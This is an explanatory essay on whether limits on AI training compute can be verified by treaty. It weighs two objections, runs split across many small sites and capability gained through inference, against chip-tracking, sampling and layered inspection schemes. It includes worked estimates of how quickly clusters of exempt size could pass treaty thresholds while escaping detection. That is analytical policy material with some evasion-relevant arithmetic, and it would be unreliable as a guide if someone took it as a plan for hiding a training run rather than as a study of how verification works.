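# Decentralized training and inference-time scaling as ways around the verification of AI training runs

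## What the verification of a training run relies on

Verifying AI training runs means checking that nobody trains an AI model with more computation than a law or an international agreement allows. It matters most for proposals to limit or pause AI development by treaty, because rival states are unlikely to stop on each other's word alone. Inspectors' work is much easier because developers have so far needed thousands of specialized chips to train the most capable models, and have mostly kept those chips in big data centers that are hard to hide. Critics think this advantage will not last. A developer could spread one training run over many small sites, or train a smaller model within the rules and get the missing capability later, from further training or from extra computation each time someone uses the model.

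### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that needs the most communication between chips, the developer feeds in a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. Software then measures the error and calculates a small correction to every parameter that would have reduced it. This list of corrections, the gradient, is about as large as the model itself. The software applies the gradient and repeats the step with the next batch of text, many thousands of times over weeks or months.

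Post-training is any training done after pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Part of reinforcement learning therefore consists of running the model, as in ordinary use.

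Running a finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. The computation used to run the model is called inference compute. In late 2024 OpenAI released a "reasoning" model, and Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Writing out the reasoning takes more inference compute. When developers use more inference compute to get a better answer, they call it test-time compute.

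The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers that it takes, in FLOP. For pretraining, a standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradient costs about twice as much again, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. (Some models use only part of their parameters on each token; N is then that part.) A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

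One can also estimate a run's compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes both methods and suggests comparing their results to check what a developer declares.

### Why the chips need fast links

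Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual reference point for AI hardware. It performs about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in the common 16-bit format. A single H100 at full speed would take more than 30 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The example model also would not fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, since 100 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes.

Developers therefore cut the model into parts and place these on different chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth within every step. They also run several copies of the whole model in parallel, each on its own share of the text, a method called data parallelism. In the standard method, the copies pool their gradients after every step so that they stay identical. For the example model, this means moving roughly 200 gigabytes each time. Over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for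 a home or an office, each transfer takes about a minute, and the chips may be idle during it. This is why AI data centers use expensive interconnect, and why developers are interested in low-communication algorithms, with which the copies exchange data less often.

Shavit (2023) proposed an early design for monitoring training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He pointed out that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does, so someone with a copy of a finished model could run it on consumer hardware. To enforce rules on use exhaustively through the hardware, governments would have to police private citizens' computers, which he called ethically unacceptable. His scheme therefore covers the creation of the most dangerous models, and he expected that society would probably need other laws against misuse.

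### The chain of inference

An inspector who looks for chips is really looking for dangerous models. Three inferences connect the two:

1. A dangerously capable model takes a large amount of training compute.
2. A large amount of training compute takes many specialized chips, unless the developer is willing to wait for years.
3. Chips that train one model together have to sit in large, well-connected clusters, which inspectors can find.

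Link 1, from capability to compute, is an empirical regularity. Erben and colleagues cite scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more compute to train them. Compute is also a practical proxy for capability, because a regulator can estimate it before a run begins, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

The link between training compute and capability is loose, though, and it changes over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, which they admit is controversial. Erben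 and colleagues find that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has already weakened, partly because of test-time compute and partly because developers now train on data generated by other models. The objection from post-training and inference compute is that if a model can gain enough capability after a modest pretraining run, an inspector can learn little about its capability from that run's FLOP count.

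Link 2, from compute to chips, is almost a matter of arithmetic, since a run that needs more compute needs more chips, and both objections are consistent with it. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. An evader who spreads a run across a hundred small sites therefore still has to obtain all the chips, and few companies make them.

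Multi-site training, which splits one training run across several sites, affects link 3, from chips to visible clusters. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, according to Kryś and colleagues, and a single site drawing that much power is conspicuous. Scher and colleagues judge that data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 chips) are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By splitting a run, an evader can replace a site that a satellite might pick out with smaller ones that could pass for office server rooms.

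A verifier has to check how chips are used as well as find them, since a party may declare a data center and then misuse it. In Shavit's design for such checks, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in its memory. The owner would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and test whether retraining from the owner's record would have produced the saved snapshots. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock.

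Shavit acknowledged that the scheme could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size, because these could be done on consumer hardware and chips sold before the scheme began. He also said it would be useful only if large-scale training remained the way to produce the most advanced models.

### The rules at stake

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which developers must report a training run, allow it to be monitored or not carry it out. Existing laws use thresholds in the mildest of these ways. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, limit its risks and report serious incidents. This threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers'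 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by moving computation from pretraining to post-training, but the computation customers later use to run the model does not count. The revenue test for large developers is more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First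 AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe.

Neither law forbids a large training run. Both mainly cover big companies that advertise their models and have little reason to hide a data center. A ban between rival powers would be harder to verify, and the fullest draft of one is the agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the agreement. The team acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

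Their draft has three thresholds:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance, and it may start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is forbidden, and the draft counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is forbidden.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the 10^24 ceiling costs about a million dollars. MIRI argues that because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, the limit should be well below anything that might be enough. MIRI also acknowledges that a low limit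 makes verification harder, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000.

### What one small cluster can do

The draft agreement exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties must register any larger cluster and keep it in a facility open to inspection. To prevent people from dividing a large cluster into exempt pieces, the original text also applies the rule to networked clusters. Chips qualify if they "are physically co-located", if their "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" (here, the sum of the connections between separate server boxes) is greater than 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

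MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters picked 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the interconnect of AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. The post also adds a memory limit to the definition. Under the third test, joining small clusters for a secret run is illegal at any connection speed, but this is hard to prove because the owner of one small group of chips can deny that it is related to the others.

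A single exempt cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. This assumes that the chips reach 40% of their rated speed, because they spend part of a training run waiting for data. The cluster then delivers 16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and needs roughly 1.6 × 10^8 seconds. Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favorable to the evader, a faster 8-bit number format and 50% utilization, and arrive at two years. Even a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long, as MIRI notes, and somebody might discover it before it ended.

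The results change when clusters work together. The whole table uses the 40% assumption, and the last column is calculated as if 100 clusters of 16 chips were as efficient apart as they would be in one place.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | One cluster of 16 H100s | 100 such clusters, no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: report and seek approval | 18 days | 4 hours |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on post-training | 6 months | 2 days |
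| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 5 years | 18 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: duties for providers | 50 years | 6 months |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53: duties for developers | 500 years | 5 years |

Real clusters would waste some computation because they are separated, and how much is one of the main technical disputes about multi-site training. Even if they wasted nine tenths of it, the hundred clusters would still pass the 10^24 ceiling in about six months.

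The ceiling on post-training looks even weaker, because one exempt cluster could exceed it alone in half a year, or in 73 days under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. The evader could also start from an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the parameters.

### Distributed and decentralized training

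The terms for training across several sites are muddled. "Distributed training" used to mean training on more than one chip, which now describes every large model. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving it for training across physically distant sites under one coordinating organization. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained in several data centers, is distributed in this sense. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralized training" for runs on hardware from many contributors, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet with contributors on different continents, although they add that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized.

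A verifier has different reasons to worry about decentralized and distributed training. A volunteer network normally recruits in public, so its existence is no secret, but Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody may be able to shut it down. A government or company that meant to break a treaty would more likely control all the hardware itself, tell as few people as possible and direct the run from one place. That is distributed training, but discussions of evasion often call it decentralized. Even MIRI's post on catching "distributed" operations describes the evader's equipment as a "decentralized network of small nodes", where a node is the computing hardware at one site.

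The mix-up matters because much of the public evidence about training over ordinary internet connections comes from decentralized projects. A single covert operator would have an easier time in some respects, because it could choose matching hardware for every node and would not have to guard against unreliable or dishonest contributors. But it would also have to keep all its sites secret, which volunteer projects do not have to do.

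## The two objections as their proponents put them

Few people defend training compute as a complete measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, support compute thresholds but call them one tool among many. A treaty that caps training runs relies more heavily on this measure, because it determines which runs are legal. One objection to relying on it, the multi-site objection, is that developers can split a run across sites. The other, the inference objection, is that they can add the missing capability after training. Most people who raise these objections were writing about the regulation of AI companies, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a treaty between rival states.

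### The multi-site objection

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers can train a capable model on chips at many separate sites, or soon will be able to.
2. From outside, a small site looks like any other organization's computers.
3. Regulators find training runs by looking for large clusters, or for customers who use a lot of compute in one place.

It follows that a developer who splits a run finely enough can exceed the limit without anyone noticing.

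Dean Ball set out an early version of the decentralized training objection in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He uses "decentralized training" to mean any run spread over several data centers, even if a single company controls the run.

Ball's first objection, which is unrelated to splitting, is that computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, including startups that legislators never meant to burden. Legislators can raise the threshold, but developers also learn to do more with less computation, and a small model soon matches the large models of a few years earlier. Ball gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks.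 A later paper, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), supports his point about falling costs. Its median projection is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26.

Ball's argument about splitting training runs is aimed at know-your-customer rules, which would require data centers to check who rents their computers. The US Commerce Department had proposed such a rule, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included one too. Checking everybody would be a huge burden, so SB 1047 covered only customers who rented enough compute to train a model the bill regulated. Ball objects that evaders can work out from such a cutoff exactly how to avoid a check. If they divide a run among three or four data centers, or many more, no single data center has a customer large enough to check.

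He is much less sure of the technology. In 2024 nobody knew whether a run could span data centers with different owners, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether it would work on mixed hardware. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will train advanced models on volunteers' home computers, as Folding@home does for protein simulations. He is persuaded because nearly everyone in the field would gain from better multi-site training. Large companies could draw two gigawatts in each of five places instead of ten in one, universities with a few hundred chips each could pool them, and Chinese developers could make better use of the chips available to them under US export controls.

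These incentives make progress likely, but not every kind of progress helps an evader. A large company wants to join a few enormous sites, probably over dedicated fiber-optic cable, and every one of them would still be visible by satellite. Premise 1 requires a run that works across sites small enough to escape attention, which is harder.

Ball's evader exploits a gap in the law, since each data center's operator sees only a legal customer. But a split run would be plainly illegal under MIRI's draft agreement, so the objection would then rest on premise 2, that nobody could detect the run.

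### Split workloads and the missing off-switch

Kryś and colleagues call the practice that worries Ball "compute structuring", by analogy with bank customers who split their transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They think low-communication algorithms make it much more feasible, though they don't know how likely anyone is to try it. A cloud company might notice how much data a customer's machines exchange with outside addresses, but Kryś and colleagues expect that operators could disguise some of this traffic. Cloud companies would also have to share information about their customers to recognize several rentals as parts of one run, and Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

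*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI through chips, repeats an example from the research organization RAND. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. But 58 jobs produce one model only if they keep exchanging updates, and that exchange makes multi-site training difficult and gives a monitor something to look for.

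Kryś and colleagues' second worry is how to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, governments keep some control, because running the model at scale takes specialized chips, mostly in data centers that officials can order to shut down. A true peer-to-peer network would have no central site to shut down. Its nodes would coordinate directly with one another, and newcomers could join without anyone's approval. If some machines dropped out, the rest would reorganize and carry on. People who work on decentralized AI have also recognized this "no off-switch" problem, and Kryś and colleagues know of no clear solution. For a treaty, this is mostly an enforcement problem, since inspectors might know all about the network and still be unable to stop it.

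They still support governing compute. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can also adopt any improvement in low-communication training, and they think export controls on chips will remain valuable. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good on balance, but list benefits such as training on private data that never leaves its owner. To strengthen compute governance, they recommend better customer checks, workload monitoring, and mechanisms built into the chips.

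### Mueller's rejection of AI governance

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes much further. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he denies that "AI" is a separate thing that governments could regulate. He regards AI applications as the latest products of a single worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. To govern them, a government would have to govern data, chip production, the internet, cloud companies and software together. No state has authority over the whole system, and Mueller warns that some proposals would centralize power to an extraordinary degree.

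Mueller developed the case in a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy* whose title begins "It's just distributed computing". By Ansari's account, Mueller argues that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature and adds that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if multi-site training keeps improving.

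The article also contains a quite different argument, which Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, reprinted in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) after the AI company Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause. Mueller grants that governments might detect violations reliably, but says a pause would fail anyway because the major powers would not trust each other enough to stop or to open their hardware to foreign inspectors. Each would have a strong incentive to defect, and nobody could force a large country to comply. If a pause did work, he writes, it would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

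These two arguments need separate answers. The argument about trust and enforcement is political, and no measurement of how well multi-site training works could confirm or refute it. The argument about distributed computing depends on whether AI hardware is inseparable from computing in general. That is nearly true for small models that run on a laptop, but much less so for training large models, which takes specialized chips. Tracking those chips is a big job, but far smaller than governing all computing.

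Ball shares some of Mueller's doubts about control. He wants policymakers to treat AI as a discovery about nature and to build institutions that can cope with it. He expects attempts at control to turn out like the war on drugs and drive AI development "into the dark". But someone can accept everything Ball says about splitting training across sites and reach the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the essay in Hyperdimensional argued that chips are by far the best place to enforce a rule, since it is nicer to shut off a company's data center than to jail its employees. Between states, the commenter added, ideas and foreign military researchers are very hard to control, which leaves the chips. On this view, good multi-site training would weaken nearly every enforceable form of AI governance, and that would be a serious loss.

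### The inference objection

The second argument would hold even if inspectors caught every illegal training run:

1. A limit on training compute caps the computation that goes into making a model.
2. People can make a finished model more capable by spending more computation each time they run it.
3. The limit does not cover that later computation, and extending it to do so would be hard.

If all three are true, a limit that everybody obeys still fails to cap capability.

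In February 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, set out the inference-scaling objection in full in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, written for the research organization Forethought. He was responding to reports that ever larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains, and to OpenAI's o1, whose scores on a mathematics test rose with the amount of inference compute. He treats two cases separately because they have different consequences for regulators.

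**More inference at deployment.** In this case developers stop scaling up pretraining, or nearly so, and new capability comes from letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

E = P + 0.7 × I

Here P is the order of magnitude of the pretraining compute, I is the number of factors of ten by which someone scales up the inference compute, and E is the order of magnitude of the pretraining compute that would have given similar performance. If a model is pretrained with 10^24 FLOP and its inference is scaled up 10,000 times, then E = 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which Ord rounds to 27, equivalent to a model pretrained with 10^27 FLOP. On these figures, a developer could train a model at the ceiling of MIRI's draft agreement, and a user could then get the performance of a model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.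 The factor of 0.7 summarizes earlier estimates, and Ord warns that many methods reach a plateau where more inference no longer helps.

Inference scaling also lets users choose which tasks get more computation. A larger pretraining run increases the computation needed for every task, whereas someone with a finished model can use 100,000 times the usual amount on one important problem and the normal amount on everything else. But if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Inference scaling therefore suits an actor who needs a few very good answers better than one who wants to run millions of copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a thief who steals a model to learn how to obtain chemical or biological weapons.

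Ord sees a serious difficulty with counting inference toward the threshold as well. Existing rules apply to dangerous objects, models above a certain size, whereas a threshold that included inference would apply to dangerous uses. The same model might then be over the limit for one user and under it for another, and inspectors would have to monitor what people do with a model for as long as anyone has a copy.

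A developer can use inference compute within training to produce better training data. In the simple version, a reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, software checks them, and the developer adds the correct ones to the next model's data. Ord considers this fairly uninteresting for governance, since it mostly lets pretraining keep growing.

A more ambitious version, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats a cycle:

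1. Run the current model with a great deal of inference compute, so that it performs better than usual.
2. Train a new model to give those better answers directly, without the extra computation.
3. Start again from the new model.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. At first it played well only by searching through thousands of possible moves. After 40 days of training on the results of its own searches, it played at about the level of a human professional without searching. Training had put into its parameters an ability that at first required a lot of inference compute. Ord is unsure whether this will work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no developer had visibly managed it.

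The computation in this second case still counts as training compute, because the EU AI Act includes inference carried out during training. Ord's concern is secrecy. The Act's duties begin when a company places the model on the European market, so a company could repeat the cycle many times internally before anyone outside learned how capable its best model had become. Treaty inspectors would face a related problem. They could forbid the post-training in step 2, but a treaty may well allow step 1, which is ordinary inference.

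Ord softened his view during 2025. In February he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, but in October he wrote only of complicating it. He now argues that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with more training compute also gain from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those that used the most compute. He suggests testing models with a generous inference budget, or adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference.

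His reassurance helps a regulator who wants to find the few most capable models in the world. It helps much less with a treaty that sets a fixed ceiling, because the parties need every model below the ceiling to be safe, not just less dangerous than a model above it.

### Hooker and "The Inference Gap"

Some critics doubted the link between compute and danger before reasoning models appeared. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the link is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale. She pointed out that no model then in use met the criteria in President Biden's executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. She argued that such a threshold reflected a belief about future dangers and did little to audit the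 harm existing models were doing. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she also objected that thresholds don't account for techniques that improve a model while it runs.

Hooker limits her criticism to compute thresholds "as currently implemented", which she calls shortsighted and likely to fail. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, draws on her essay. It recommends thresholds that change over time, additional ways of choosing which models to examine, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also supports thresholds, while describing several ways to gain capability that training compute does not reflect.

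A paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML brings the inference objection up to date. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, identifies three failures of rules that look only at training:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can train below the threshold and reach frontier performance through inference.
- **Evaluation staleness:** evaluators test a model with a fixed inference budget before release, and users later run it with a larger one.
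- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors often cannot see the reasoning a model writes out, and when they can, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, make all three worse. One task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own extended reasoning. Caparelli Piochi describes a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. On its own and with a standard budget, the model scores below the level that evaluators consider dangerous. Once it can run code, search the web and try repeatedly, it can look for weaknesses in a target, test attacks and find newly published vulnerabilities.

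His main example of threshold decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of o1. R1 shows that a model well under the EU's threshold can compete with a leading one. It is weaker evidence of how much of the performance came from inference, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, and o1 was a reasoning model too. R1's training run was also above the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so it isn't an example of a model that would fall below a strict treaty's limit.

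Caparelli Piochi wants to fix the rules by having providers declare the largest inference budget they offer, evaluators test models at that budget, and developers of high-risk applications keep logs of the model's reasoning. He acknowledges that declaring a budget works only where the provider controls the hardware, and that a model with published parameters needs some other form of disclosure. A government that ran its own model in secret would not declare a budget at all. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing inference and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but he rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. A treaty that answered the inference objection by governing inference would therefore rely on tools that are weakest against such states, where it would need them most.

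### How the objections combine

The two objections dispute different steps in the argument that dangerous models require visible clusters, so answering one does not answer the other. People could still get more from legal models through inference if split runs proved too slow to be practical, and they could still exceed the limit with a split run if inference gains leveled off early.

Each objection also addresses a weakness in the other. A large run is hard to split across sites because they have to exchange so much data, but if inference can supply part of the capability, the evader needs a smaller run. Heavy inference takes many chips, which would normally require a conspicuous data center, but inference is much easier than training to spread over many locations. Ord points out that this makes it harder for governments to track new frontier models by watching the largest data centers.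 He also expects customer checks and export controls to become less effective, because more companies can supply the compute.

Both objections apply to reinforcement learning. Much of the work consists of generating rollouts, which is inference, and a site with its own copy of the model can do that without constant contact with the others. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that decentralized training is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning requires fewer parameter updates between devices. Kryś and colleagues also consider post-training particularly well suited to slow connections. The combined worry is that someone could start from a published model, do no pretraining, and improve the model at scattered sites with work that largely resembles ordinary use.

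An evader who relies on inference still needs chips, and may need more of them, because with many tasks the added inference compute exceeds the training compute it replaces. How much an evader could do depends on how many chips the inspectors don't know about.

### Three different conclusions

People who cite these arguments often move between three conclusions that need different evidence.

**Compute thresholds are badly set.** Either the number is wrong or it measures the wrong thing. Ball's point about aging thresholds, Hooker's essay, and most of "The Inference Gap" support this conclusion. It is the best supported of the three, and it could hold even if verification were perfect, because inspectors can accurately enforce a badly chosen limit. Its remedies are also the easiest to name, and include a different number, regular updates, or capability tests alongside the FLOP count.

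**Verification is burdensome.** On this view, inspectors could still catch violations, but they would need to inspect more sites, get more information from cloud companies and intrude more on ordinary computing. Kryś and colleagues support this conclusion. So does Ansari, who finds that the technologies a treaty most needs, such as chips that measure their own use, are among the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Mueller's warning about worldwide surveillance is also a form of this objection, since he thinks nobody should accept such surveillance for the sake of verification.

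**Verification is impossible.** On this view, no acceptable effort would be enough. Mueller and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* both come close to saying so. The latter accepts nuclear arms control as a model for AI agreements but says the analogy "collapses" on enforcement. It argues that a nuclear weapons program needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread around the world. That is true of algorithms and talent but doubtful for compute, because advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories.

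The first conclusion can lead to the third. If a threshold is too high to prevent danger, the obvious fix is to lower it, which MIRI acknowledges makes verification harder. If it is lowered far enough, a forbidden run fits on hardware that private citizens own, where Shavit thought exhaustive enforcement would be ethically unacceptable. Whether a treaty would have to go that far depends on how little training compute a dangerous model needs once its users can add compute at inference, and on how small the pieces of a split run can be.

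A successful demonstration of multi-site training shows only that the computation works. An evader would also have to acquire the chips, supply the sites with power and staff, and keep everyone involved quiet for months while other governments were looking. To show that verification is impossible, a critic would have to argue that an evader could do all of this.

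## The case that verification survives both objections

Most defenders of verification accept that developers can split a training run across sites, and that extra inference compute can make a model more capable. They reply that inspectors can count chips as well as look for big clusters, and that an agreement needs only a good chance of catching violations in time. They also think the parties can extend the rules to inference.

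### Counting chips

Low-communication methods change where a developer can put its chips, but Kryś and colleagues stress that they don't change how many it needs. A verifier can trace those chips through manufacturing, sales and payments, which doesn't require satellite imagery.

In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even counting all of each company's sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' computing use and network traffic, and they could share it to catch the split rentals that worried Ball. The article adds that the sites would need huge amounts of fiber-optic cable between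 them, and that people would notice the construction work. This holds only if the sites have to exchange a lot of data.

Under a strict treaty, inspectors would have far more owners to watch. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s together cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Heim and Pilz also describe governments that oversee companies. If the violator is itself a government, its cloud companies won't report it, and it can order several of them to pool their chips.

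To check a government's compliance, a verifier would have to track chips from the factory. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Once chips were tracked, the verifier could inspect a random sample of all the chips in the world, as Shavit proposed. The chance of picking a chip that took part in a forbidden run depends on how many chips took part, not on where they were. Shavit says his scheme still applies when someone splits high-end chips across several data centers.

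He worked out how many inspections this would take. His example assumes 10 million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Suppose that someone uses about 1,300 of them for a month to spend 10^25 FLOP on a model that has already passed the legal limit. (Snapshots from before that point would prove nothing.) Roughly one chip in 8,000 then holds an incriminating snapshot. Inspectors who check 19,000 random chips that month have a 90% chance of finding at least one:

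1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^19,000 ≈ 0.9

Inspectors would check about 232,000 chips over a year. If each inspector can check 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021 to inspect nuclear sites. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, would require about ten times as many inspectors.

That is affordable for a treaty of this importance. But the calculation assumes that every chip keeps the log Shavit wants, which today's chips don't, and that inspectors know about every chip. An evader would exploit the second assumption by using chips from before tracking began or chips that never entered the records.

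### A good chance of catching a violation in time

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for warning signs that are "early and reliable", an idea they connect to a 1946 report on the control of atomic energy. A warning is early if it comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation is very likely to set it off. Critics often hold verification to a stricter standard, writing as if one undetected run would refute the whole idea.

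How likely is likely enough depends on what the violator stands to gain. Suppose a state would gain G from a successful violation and lose L if others detected it. With a detection probability of p, cheating is a losing bet on average when

p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, any detection probability above 50% deters it. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the probability must exceed 90%. A state that expects superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of its rivals may value success even more highly, so a treaty on AI probably needs a higher detection rate than one on fishing quotas.

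Early detection helps here because it also removes the gain from the run. A state that has to stop halfway through takes the risk without getting a finished model.

Shavit's example falls short of this standard. It gives inspectors a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, but by then the model exists and, as he points out, its owner can copy it undetected. He suggests that inspectors could catch the run earlier by sampling chips continuously and aiming to detect training at a fraction of the limit, which takes more inspections. Even that may be too slow if the limit is low, since a hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they lost no efficiency. In that case, the verifier's best chance is in the months before the run, while the evader is buying chips and setting up sites. Several of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe apply to that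 stage, including analyzing customs records and large payments.

### How independent layers combine

No single method meets the standard, so defenders combine several. Wasil and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the holes of one slice lie over the solid parts of the next. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, develop the idea furthest. They describe six "largely independent" layers:

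1. Security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips compute.
2. Network taps, which sample the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors attached to the hardware, which measure things like power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all of the computation.
4. Programs that encourage and protect whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. The work of national intelligence agencies.

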